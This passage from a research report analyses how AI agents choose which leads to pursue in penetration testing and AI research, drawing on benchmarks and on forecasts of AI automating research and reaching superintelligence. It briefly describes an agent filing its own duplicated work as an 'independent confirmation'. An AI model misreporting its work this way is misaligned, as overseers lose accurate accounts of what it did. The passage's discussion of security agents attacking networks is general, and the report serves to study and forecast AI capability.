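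A long stretch without improvement is a poor reason to stop. After such a stretch, an improvement in the next few minutes is less likely, but the stretch does not predict how large the improvement will be. The size depends on headroom, the gap between the run's best score and the level other runs reach. Two runs by the same model had each gone about a tenth of the budget without improving. The run at 65 points went on to gain 22.7, and the run at 91 gained 1.0.

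The value of continuing is the chance of an improvement multiplied by its likely size. A run with a 5% chance of gaining 20 points in the next hour is worth more than one with a 10% chance of gaining 4, even if the first has been stuck for longer. PentestGPT v2's difficulty score counts past failures but doesn't include an estimate of how much could still be gained. A tester on an unfamiliar network couldn't easily provide that estimate, because nobody knows how much there is to find.

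Zheng and colleagues used the recorded runs to calculate what different scaffold rules would have achieved. Starting a fresh run whenever an agent quit, and keeping the best result, added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE, mostly by using the agents' leftover time. When the rule also restarted agents that had gone a fifth of the budget without improving, those scores fell by 4.6 and 11.5 points. The loss from switching leads may be smaller, because a restart discards the work in progress, while an agent that moves to another lead keeps what it has learned.

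The same agent can drop some leads too early and pursue others too long. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) reports that security agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. Some then gave up, while others repeated failing commands or started over. A scaffold that only makes agents more persistent would help those that gave up but hurt the others.

### Following abandoned leads to the end

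Evaluators can count the leads an agent was wrong to drop by restoring a random sample of the moments when it dropped a lead and making the agent keep pursuing that lead.

Suppose an agent gives up on a login page after an hour. The evaluator restores that moment ten times, blocks every other target and allows two more hours, and the agent gets in three times. In ten other runs, the agent moves on as it had chosen to, also with two hours. If it gets in somewhere else four times, dropping the page was right, even though the page was vulnerable. If it gets in only once, dropping the page was probably wrong, but the evaluator would need about 30 runs of each kind for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

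Blocking the alternatives is safer than telling the agent to keep trying. That instruction may lead the agent to infer that there is something to find, which is information it lacked when it gave up. The extra time also needs a limit, because almost any lead might produce something useful eventually.

The closest studies to this design are of written reasoning, where continuing an abandoned idea takes little compute. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) tests whether an abandoned line of reasoning was enough to reach the right answer. In many wrong answers, the model had started with a correct idea and left it too soon. *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports that hasty switching is more common on harder problems and in wrong answers, but this doesn't prove that switching causes the errors, since hard problems could cause both.

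Some of these drops do little harm. According to *ARBOR* (2026), a model that drops a branch usually loses time rather than the answer. It returns to the branch about 20% of the time on some tasks and up to 70% on others. Dropping a finished solution is more harmful. Between a sixth and a third of failed attempts contained a complete, correct solution that the model had abandoned. Because a model may return to a branch, evaluators should wait until the end of a run before counting a drop as final. PentestGPT v2, for instance, reconsiders dropped branches when it finds a new password that might open them.

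For agents, the BAGEN experiment offers an approximation that takes fewer resources. Lin and colleagues recorded each run to its end before asking the model whether the run could still succeed, so they know which runs succeeded even though the model would have abandoned them. However, a run that failed once might have succeeded on another attempt, so some drops that look sensible may be wrong. The method also covers only drops the model would have made if asked, and the leads an agent actually abandoned during the run stay unexplored.

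Another way to force agents to continue is to refuse to let them stop. Zheng and colleagues describe a benchmark called EdgeBench, whose scaffold keeps agents working for up to 12 hours. Of the progress the models made between hours 2 and 12, 31–43% came after hour 6. Progress had slowed, but an agent that quit at hour 6 would have given up a substantial part of what it could achieve. These figures are averages over whole tasks, so they can't be used to identify which individual leads the agents were wrong to drop.

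## How triage skill changes with better models and more computation

Agents' poor choices would matter less if each new model made fewer of them. Developers can also try to improve an agent's results without training a new model, by letting it think for longer or running several agents at once. TasteVal provides most of the evidence on newer models and longer thinking because it tested 20 models spanning three years, one of them at several levels of effort.

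### Newer models

TasteVal's compute multiplier, which compares the chip time that experts and a model need to reach the same score, rose about 85-fold between GPT-4 in June 2023 and Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that it doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (1.7 to 5.0). They fitted these trends to the 17 models that were at the frontier when released. Only six came out before the trend changed, which is one reason the earlier interval is so wide.

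A straight line, which would indicate exponential growth at a constant rate, fits the logarithm of the multiplier fairly poorly across the 17 models. The oldest and newest models lie above the line, and the ones in between lie below it. To test whether the slope had changed, Jaffe and Sherburn split the models into an earlier and a later group and fitted a separate line to each. They tried every release date that left at least three models on each side. For each split they calculated an F-statistic, which measures how much better two lines fit than one after accounting for the extra parameters. The largest value was 26.5, for a split at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025.

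Trying many dates and keeping the best one makes it easier to find a break by luck. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore generated 3,000 artificial series with no break by scattering errors at random around the single line. They ran the same search on each, and fewer than one in a thousand had an F statistic as large as the one from the real data.

The date of the break is less certain than its existence. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times, the largest F occurred at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples and at GPT-5.4 in 20%. The interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months allows for this uncertainty.

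Jaffe and Sherburn's results changed little when they varied the analysis, for example by comparing every model directly with the experts or by fitting a line that bends at the break but doesn't jump. The median doubling time since the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months in every variation. Evidence for the break was weakest when they left out the two newest models, but 82% of samples still showed one. Cutting runs short lengthened the doubling time, but it stayed within the original interval for any cut-off of 10 hours or more. All these checks reuse the same eight tasks, so they can't establish whether other research tasks would show the same trend.

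A general speed-up in AI doesn't seem to explain the change. If every ability had accelerated together, the multiplier would have kept doubling over the same number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general model capability that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. But it doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points (3.1 to 8.8) afterwards.

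### Why the two multipliers grow at different speeds

The performance multiplier, which compares final scores regardless of speed, comes from the same runs but grew much more slowly. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8). In the search for a break, the largest F was again at GPT-5.2, but it was only 7.2, and 12% of artificial series without a break had an F at least that large (p = 0.12).

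That result would occur by chance too often to count as evidence of a break, but it doesn't rule one out. With 17 models and noisy scores, the test could easily miss a moderate change in slope. The doubling time could also be anywhere from 8 to 30 months, so progress could have been quite a bit faster or slower after December 2025 than before.

A short derivation, which is not part of TasteVal, shows how the two measures can differ so much. Suppose an expert's score after C hours of chip time is

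s = a + b ln C,

so that every doubling of chip time adds the same amount, b ln 2. Suppose also that a model's score is higher than the expert's by d at every point. The model needs C_M hours to reach the score that the expert reaches in C_E hours, where

a + d + b ln C_M = a + b ln C_E, and therefore C_E / C_M = exp(d/b).

The compute multiplier is the ratio C_E / C_M. If b is 0.22 on the performance multiplier's scale, a score lead of 0.15 corresponds to a multiplier of 2, a lead of 0.30 to 4, and a lead of 0.46 to 8. The multiplier therefore grows exponentially when the score rises steadily.

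This explains why the compute multiplier grows faster than the score, but not why its growth sped up. Its growth speeds up only if the gains in score get larger over time, as they do when the score grows by a constant percentage. If the performance multiplier P doubles every 14.6 months, the compute multiplier's doubling time is 14.6 × b/P months. With b = 0.22, that is 14.6 months when P is 0.22, which was GPT-4's level, and 3.2 months when P reaches the experts' level of 1. One smooth trend in final scores could produce doubling times close to both of Jaffe and Sherburn's estimates, even if nothing special happened in December 2025.

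The value of 0.22 is a rough fit to TasteVal's results. It converts GPT-5's performance multiplier of 0.53 into a compute multiplier of 0.12, which matches the measured figure. It converts Opus 5.5's 1.14 into 1.9, compared with a measured 2.30. For o1 and Opus 4.5, it gives less than half the measured value.

Jaffe and Sherburn's test can't rule out a smooth curve, because it only compares a fit of two straight lines with a fit of one. A curve that steepens gradually would also lie above a single straight line at both ends and below it in the middle. However, the multiplier more than doubled between Opus 4.5 (0.12) and GPT-5.2 (0.28), which came out within weeks of each other. That looks more like a jump, although the two models' intervals overlap.

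If the change was gradual, 3.0 months is an average over part of a curve, not a lasting rate. The future rate would then depend on whether final scores keep growing by the same percentage and whether extra chip time keeps adding to the experts' scores as it has so far.

### Trends on other tests

Other tests of judgment show slower progress, or none that is visible.

| Test | What the model does | Change with newer models |
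|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, compute multiplier | Directs experiments and sees the results | Has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 |
| TasteVal, performance multiplier | The same | Doubles every 14.6 months |
| TasteVal, prediction test | Predicts the score of one experiment | Error falls by about 0.05 a year |
| SnyderBench, designs | Designs a political science study | Win rate has risen from 9% for GPT-4 to over half for almost all 2026 models |
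| SnyderBench, questions | Chooses what the study asks | New models still mostly lose |
| TASTE | Picks the better of two proposals | No clear trend |

TasteVal and TASTE show the sharpest contrast. TasteVal's compute multiplier rose about tenfold, from 0.12 for Opus 4.5 to 1.29 for Opus 5.0. TASTE scores show no matching rise across the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, which came out over roughly the same period, between October 2025 and July 2026. TASTE has too few pairs of proposals to reliably detect an improvement of five or even ten points, but it would probably have detected one that brought the models close to the researchers' level.

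Models are improving steadily on the prediction test. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted an S-shaped curve to the errors, and if that trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap between the simplest rule and the noise floor by October 2030 (October 2029 to December 2031). This is compatible with a compute multiplier that doubles in months, because a ratio of computing times has no upper limit, while an error can't fall below the noise floor.

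Penetration testing offers only snapshots of how triage skill changes. In some of the tests described earlier, different scaffolds running on the same model scored within ten points of each other. Such small gaps may mean that models now supply some of the judgment that scaffolds used to supply. But the gaps don't measure triage alone, and they can be much larger when there are more leads to choose from, as they were for GPT-5 on the university network.

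These tests measure different skills, so their trends can differ without contradicting each other. Models have improved most at tasks where someone else has set the goal, whether they get feedback, as in TasteVal, or only have to write a convincing design, as in SnyderBench. They show little sign of progress at judging which questions or proposals are worth pursuing. People also agree least about those judgments, so these tests may fail to detect some progress.

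### More thinking

Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 at three levels of effort, which control how much text the model generates while it thinks. Its compute multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. The intervals overlap, but the multiplier increased 2.2-fold from low to maximum effort, equivalent to about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate.

Some of the growth in TasteVal's multiplier may therefore come from longer thinking. Jaffe and Sherburn ran nearly every reasoning model at its highest setting, which differs between models. For example, Opus 4.5 had a limit of 24,000 thinking tokens, while later Opus models ran at "max". At low effort, Opus 5.0 scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort (0.59). Comparing old and new models using the same amount of thinking would show how much of the growth remains.

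A modified scaffold forced Opus 5.0 to think more between experiments. The model had to generate 200,000 tokens before it could wait for a result, unless the experiment finished first. On the six tasks in this comparison, the forced version was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 at ordinary maximum effort, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18, and its total cost was 53% higher. The main results list multipliers of 2.11 for the forced version and 1.29 for ordinary maximum effort, which would suggest a larger gain, but the two figures probably cover different sets of tasks.

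The forced version also searched the literature more widely, often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment, and listed the conditions under which it would cancel one. It cancelled about one experiment in seven, compared with one in 18 for the ordinary version and one in nine for the experts. Setting these conditions in advance might help agents like those Zhang and colleagues studied, which recognised useless search results but kept searching anyway. But Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test this habit separately, so the gain may come from something else in the extra thinking, or from chance.

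The extra thinking is worth its price only if the experiments use enough computation. A 1.38-fold gain would cut 40 hours of chip time to about 29, which saves only $28 at Jaffe and Sherburn's price of $2.50 an hour. Their figures imply that the extra thinking cost roughly $140 per run. If each experiment ran on more than about five chips and the thinking cost the same, the saving would exceed the cost. Leading AI companies run experiments on far more chips than that, so even a small gain in efficiency could cover the cost of a lot of extra thinking. For a small project, switching to Opus 5.5 made more sense, since the forced version of Opus 5.0 cost 42% more and wasn't measurably better.

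Thinking for longer doesn't improve every kind of judgment. Baig and colleagues tested five models on TASTE at different levels of reasoning effort, having them both compare two proposals and score one at a time. Only Fable 5 improved with more effort in both settings.

### More agents

The simplest way to use several agents is to give them the same task and keep the best result. Suppose the final scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, on the scale where the expert scores 1. The best of three runs will beat the average run by about 0.085. If scores follow the curve in the derivation above, one run with three times the chip time would gain 0.24. A single long run is therefore a better use of the same computation, as long as it keeps improving.

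Papailiopoulos (2026) found in *Fork-and-Flush* that independent runs of one agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores, and that a lot of extra computation didn't close the gaps. Each run tended to stay within a group of similar solutions, which the paper calls an idea basin. As a remedy, the paper proposes a scaffold that periodically splits the agent into parallel copies, each of which keeps the files but starts with an empty conversation. After a fixed time, the agent continues from the highest-scoring copy.

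Across 13 long research and engineering tasks, this method beat a single run by 66.0% and the best of several independent runs by 44.4%, with the same total computation. These figures imply that the best of several runs was about 15% better than one long run. Restarting with an empty conversation may help an agent drop a lead that its earlier reasoning keeps bringing it back to. But the copies also share what the agent has built so far, and the overall result doesn't separate the two effects. The method also needs a score that shows which copy is ahead, which a penetration tester on a real network doesn't have.

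Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarises an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates that putting ten times as many agents on a team helps only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. A team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance, but each member used half as many as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. Economists find similar losses in human research and call them "stepping on toes".

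Agents can duplicate each other's work by choosing the same leads. In *Many agents, few projects*, Averroes Labs let 120 frontier agents each choose an AI safety project. Fantl (2026) reports in *Dear autonomous researcher* that their choices were as concentrated as if they had split evenly across about 60 projects. People given the same freedom spread out far more.

The agents spread out much more when they used a weighted random draw. An agent divides the field into five to ten options, weights each by how much promising work it contains, and draws one with a real random number generator. It repeats this with narrower options until it reaches one concrete project. Two agents were then as likely to choose the same project as if each had picked at random from about 890 equally likely projects. Listing the options and then picking a favourite didn't clearly help, so the draw itself made the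 difference.

The draw sometimes gives an agent a project that it considers worse than its favourite, and Averroes Labs couldn't measure how much value this loses. If 120 agents choose at random from 60 equally likely projects, they cover about 52 of them, while with 890 projects they cover about 112. By this rough calculation, if a second agent on the same project adds nothing, the draw is worthwhile as long as the projects it assigns are worth, on average, at least 46% as much as the favourites. The threshold would be higher if duplicates had some value, for example by catching errors or succeeding where the first agent fails.

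Running many copies of an agent at once changes what a good choice is for each copy. Weitzman's index assumes that nobody else is opening the boxes. If 120 copies all calculate the same index, they will all start with the same box, even though that would be the right choice for any one of them working alone.

Varied ideas seem to help a single agent too. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) found that agents with more diverse ideas tended to do better on MLE-bench's machine-learning competitions. Results also improved when the researchers deliberately increased the diversity, which suggests that the correlation isn't only due to stronger models having more ideas.

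The instructions that agents share may cause some of the crowding. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes 13 trial runs in which agents picked their own studies. Agents told to work in computer science kept choosing computer systems and AI tools, including studies of caches in two separate runs. When the instructions named future AI researchers as the readers, 31 of the 37 candidates Opus proposed in two runs were studies of language models or research practice. After the instructions were changed to name human researchers and practitioners, the next run of a GPT model proposed 11 studies of computer systems and none of language models or research practice. Rewording the instructions moved the agents to a different topic, but a group of agents given the new wording might well crowd together there.

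Agents that can see each other's notes can still duplicate work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents shared notes and results while working on libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Within 13 minutes, two of them built the same two features from equivalent starting points, and the second version of each didn't improve the best score. The agents noticed the first duplicate only afterwards, and one of them filed it as an independent confirmation. In the second case, one agent had posted a note claiming the work, but the other hadn't checked the notes since then.

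The paper uses this case to argue for an adviser that assigns work to the agents. The case is one episode in a run of 290 attempts, so it doesn't show how common such duplication is. When Anthropic scans open-source software for weaknesses, it avoids much of the problem by assigning each agent its own codebase or part of one, but someone other than the agents then has to decide which codebases to scan.

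## What triage skill implies for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters care about triage because AI companies can't quickly get more chips for experiments. Halving the chip time a researcher needs to reach a result helps as much as doubling the chip time they have. Once a company has automated its programming, it can write new experiments quickly but still has to wait for chips to run them, so choosing better experiments becomes one of the few remaining ways to speed up research.

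Better choices about which leads to pursue would matter less if extra labour could make up for scarce chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far AI companies can replace computing power with researchers, but the results were inconclusive, so forecasters have to make an assumption about it.

### Taste in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the reasoning behind the scenario's final stage in *Takeoff Forecast*. They divide research into choosing experiments and implementing them, and they expected AI to master implementation first because code is easier to check than a choice of experiment.

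Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the effect of scarce chips by imagining a company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast with the same chips. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the computation per hour of thought. They guess that this would cut progress per hour of thought to 22% of normal, so the company would move about 7 times as fast, not 30. They extrapolated the 22% from informal polls, one of which had six respondents.

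Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, including a factor of 3.25 from better selection of experiments. If the factors multiply, everything else contributes a factor of only about 1.9. Their forecast also assumes that selection could become at least 1,000 times better than that of the best humans. The main argument is that returns to skill don't seem to diminish sharply at the top of the human range, but this is weak evidence about skill so far beyond that range.

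### The taste-only singularity

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced that forecast with a three-stage simulation. The first stage ends when AI can do all of a company's coding, and the second when AI matches the research taste of the best human researcher. The third can lead to superintelligence, which the model defines as AI that, at nearly every cognitive task, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. Better research taste increases the value a company gets from each experiment.

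In a taste-only singularity, better taste alone keeps accelerating AI research, without more chips or better coding. Each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes less time than the one before. This happens if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Let b be the length of each doubling divided by the length of the previous one. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 26 years when b is 1.2 and a little over three years when b is 0.7. In the second case, any number of further doublings would fit into the next few weeks, until AI reached the limits of possible intelligence. A taste-only singularity occurs when b is below 1. With Lifland's parameters from December 2025, the median b was 1.2, and b was below 1 in 38% of simulations.

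The AI Futures Project had no direct measurement of how fast taste improves, so it estimated the rate from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this estimate with the one from TasteVal. They expressed both rates in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and used Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters for everything else.

| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
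|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Over 23 ECI points, taste would grow about 7-fold at the first rate and 32-fold at the second. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

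Jaffe and Sherburn describe their results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the rate since GPT-5.2 will continue, that it also holds for frontier research on many chips, and that the parts of taste they didn't measure improve equally fast. The rate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval, 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, includes the 8 points that Kokotajlo assumed.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead, who wrote the AI Futures Model with a fourth author, supported the design of TasteVal, which may help explain why its main measure fits their model so well. The measure assumes that taste acts as a multiplier on computing power, so TasteVal can't count as independent support for that idea. This isn't a reason to distrust the experimental results.

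The shift of 1.6 years is large, but forecasts of this kind often move a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

### A threshold for self-sustaining progress

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when AI progress would speed up without more staff or chips. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which contribute more research effort and so lead to better algorithms. Progress accelerates only if this loop is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

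Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient, so training a model of a given ability takes half the computation. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, this raises the ECI by 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points. It also uses up the easier ideas, so maintaining the same rate of progress takes twice as much research effort. For more capable models to supply all of that increase, they must raise research effort by ln 2 / 4.5 = 0.154, or about 15%, for each ECI point.

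Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 0.09, based on reports from Anthropic's staff that Claude made them four times as productive. If the productivity gain was close to zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, 16 ECI points earlier, the logarithm of productivity has grown by ln 4 / 16 = 0.087 per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about half, which is less than the required doubling.

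Cunningham and colleagues note that the fourfold gain is probably too high because it rests on the staff's own impressions. But 0.087 is an average over the whole period, and they believe the effect is getting stronger. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

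### Why the result depends on full automation

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable AI helps only by doing more research work per unit of computation used to run it. They leave taste to future work. Jaffe and Sherburn add it as a second effect, because an AI with better taste also gets more out of each experiment. A doubling every 4.6 points is a growth rate of ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151 per point, which almost reaches the threshold by itself. But this rate applies only to the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI.

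If AI directs all the experiments, the growth in research effort per ECI point is

γS_K + 0.151S_E,

where S_K is the share of spending that goes on running AI researchers and S_E is the share that goes on experiments. The rate at which AI researchers' work improves per ECI point is γ, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. Salaries for human researchers add nothing to the sum because people don't get better at research when the ECI rises.

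The table uses this formula to calculate how large γ must be to reach 0.154 in five invented budgets.

| Human researchers | Experiments | AI researchers | γ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.16 |
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.63 |

With no human researchers, most of the estimated range for γ is high enough. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that a γ of about 0.21 is enough for almost any split of spending between experiments and AI researchers. If a third of spending still goes to people, γ must be in the upper half of its range, and even the top of the range is too low once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

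AI companies were recently much closer to the last row than the first. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Spending has shifted since then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But the formula also requires AI to direct the experiments, and METR found no evidence in its risk assessment that the four labs it examined relied on agents to set research agendas.

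Adding the taste effect to the estimate of 0.09 could count taste twice, because Anthropic's staff may have included Claude's help in choosing experiments when they judged how much it speeds up their work. The sum would pass the threshold if AI-directed experiments took just over 42% of spending, even with human researchers still on the payroll.

Across the 95% interval for TasteVal's rate, the taste effect ranges from 0.079 to 0.224 per point. The γ needed in the first budget in the table would therefore range from 0.08 to 0.23.

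### Reasons the rate may not carry over

Results from SnyderBench suggest that AIs may improve more slowly at choosing problems than at designing experiments. How much this matters depends on how good a company's research agenda already is. An AI that gets twice as much from each experiment is worth having even if it never gets better at choosing problems, as long as the agenda is reasonably good, but with a poor agenda it will reach unimportant results sooner.

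People could also keep choosing the problems. A few people setting directions for thousands of agents would use little of the budget, though the agents might have to wait for their decisions. Models may also be getting better at these decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at AI research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

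Another worry is that progress so far has come from modest optimisation. An "apple-picking" model of AI research by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty at METR formalises the idea that agents' own contributions may quickly run into diminishing returns. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks quickly at first and then runs out of fruit. TasteVal's submissions fit this model, since none contained a new invention.

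The human experts' submissions contained no new ideas either, but the forecasts depend on the trend continuing well beyond the experts' level. At TasteVal's rate, another 23 ECI points would raise the multiplier from 2.3 to about 74. A model would then need 33 minutes of chip time to match what takes the best expert 40 hours, although Opus 5.5 now spends an average of 1.7 hours on one experiment. Scores on TasteVal's scale could still rise that far, but it's hard to see how tuning and recombining known methods could produce such a gain without new ideas.

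Taste may also be slow to acquire because it comes from experience. *You can't skip exploration* attributes research output to how many experiments researchers run, how much they learn from each one, and how well they choose them. Choosing well depends on taste, and if taste has to come from the results of earlier experiments, a shortage of chips will slow the growth of taste along with the experiments. Experience also goes out of date as research moves into areas where old rules of thumb no longer hold.

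Models have sources of experience that a human researcher lacks. Kokotajlo suggests that learning from a whole fleet of deployed agents might make up for learning inefficiently from each example. Practice on small tasks is also cheap. At Opus 5.5's average cost of $282 per TasteVal run, 10,000 runs would cost less than $3 million, though practice on frontier-scale experiments would cost far more. Jaffe and Sherburn add that AI companies may not yet be training models for experimental taste, so the recent gains may be a by-product of general improvement. Deliberate training could speed up these gains.

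However, skill on small tasks may not transfer to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) has brought gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. The improvements that matter most for leading models may therefore look small in an experiment on one chip, and a Researcher trained on such experiments could learn to drop them.

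In a comment on *AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's law*, a defender of the scenario answers a related worry by calling taste "relatively domain-general". TasteVal gives this claim limited support, because models' compute multipliers vary by orders of magnitude between its eight tasks. That is more variation than one would expect if taste were a single general skill, though differences in how the tasks are scored may explain some of it.

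The trend might also be slower in research without a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from an older and a newer model, both models' multipliers fell by similar proportions. This doesn't suggest a slower trend, but a test with two models and four tasks could easily have missed one.

### When trying everything can replace triage

Taste is valuable in these forecasts because experiments are expensive. Where attempts are cheap, an agent may not need to choose at all.

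Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible weaknesses to check, 10 of them real, and a $1 attempt shows for certain whether each one is real. Trying them all costs $1,000 and trying only the real ones costs $10, so perfect triage saves $990, which is less than many experts charge for a day. If each attempt cost $1,000, it would save $990,000. In general, triage can save at most N(1 − r)a, where N is the number of leads, r is the share that are good and a is the cost of an attempt. This limit is proportional to a, so triage is worth less as attempts get cheaper.

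In much of the search for software vulnerabilities, checking a lead takes little effort. A fuzzer runs unattended, and a crash is an obvious sign that it has found something. In the experiment by Nosco and colleagues, the teams that searched broadly hardly ranked their targets and still found at least ten times as many bugs. As AI labour gets cheaper, more security work will probably become like this.

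But cheap attempts don't help much if someone has to check the results by hand. In the earlier example on precision, an expert at $100 an hour would charge $5,900 to check the agent's 59 reports, even if the 1,000 attempts cost only $1 each. The expert would then have to triage the reports by deciding which to read first.

Long attacks are also a problem when the agent can't tell whether each step worked. Suppose an attack takes five steps with ten options at each. If the agent can see straight away whether a step worked, it needs at most 50 attempts. If it learns only at the end whether the whole sequence worked, it may need 100,000. With ten steps, the figures are 100 and 10 billion. Even when attempts take almost no computation, failures on a live network can lock accounts, crash services or alert the defenders.

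In frontier AI research, the attempts themselves are expensive. An experiment on 1,000 chips for a week costs $420,000 at TasteVal's price of $2.50 per chip hour, so testing 100 ideas this way would cost $42 million. Companies therefore try ideas at a very small scale first and scale up the most promising, as Kokotajlo and Lifland describe. An agent could run all the small experiments without choosing between them, but someone would still have to use their results, which may be misleading, to decide which ideas to scale up.

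Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research most where results are easy to check, for example in making existing models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. This could produce a short growth spurt. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation, and AI improves one until it needs almost no computation. Overall efficiency roughly doubles, but it can't improve much further until someone improves the other process. Forecasters who extrapolated from the spurt would greatly overestimate later progress.

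### What single-target scores and time horizons predict

Single-target security scores should therefore predict real-world results best where an agent has the resources to try every target and check every success automatically. The choice of target then makes little difference, so the score measures most of what matters, provided the real weaknesses resemble those in the test.

When agents have to choose which leads to pursue, two with the same single-target score can get very different results. The tester in the first example has time for five of twelve leads a week, and two of the twelve are real. An agent in her place that exploits 90% of the real weaknesses it pursues would find an average of 0.75 a week if it picked leads at random and 1.8 if it always picked the real ones. Raising its single-target score from 90% to 100% would improve either result by only a ninth.

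The university study has an example of this gap. GPT-5 scored almost three times as many points on the live network with the ARTEMIS scaffold as with CyAgent, although its single-target scores with the two were nearly the same. ARTEMIS also ran longer, so better choices may explain only part of the difference on the live network.

Time horizons depend more on triage than single-target scores do. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a given probability, such as 50% or 80%, where length is the time human experts take. Longer tasks usually involve more choices, so a model that chooses badly should have a shorter horizon. But the measure records only whether a model completed each task, not how much computation it used, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out. A model that tries 50 approaches can have the same horizon as one that picks the right approach first.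 If each approach required a large training run, only the second model could do the work at a reasonable cost.

AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to estimate how much computation fully automating coding would take. Kokotajlo called them the best single source of evidence, but wasn't sure whether the necessary horizon was a month or 100 years. The model also linked a particular horizon to a level of skill at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo had little confidence in that link and would have preferred to extrapolate from regular studies of how much AI speeds up programmers.

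METR researchers have also proposed an expenditure horizon, which compares what agents and people achieve for the same money. Failed attempts count against an agent because their cost is included. Jaffe and Sherburn couldn't calculate the horizon for Opus 5.5 on the four tasks they examined, because the model beat the human experts at every budget observed. Where it can be calculated, the measure still combines choosing with executing, so an agent can score well because its attempts are cheap, even if it chooses leads poorly. To predict how that agent would do when attempts become expensive, a forecaster would also need to know how many leads it tried for each success.
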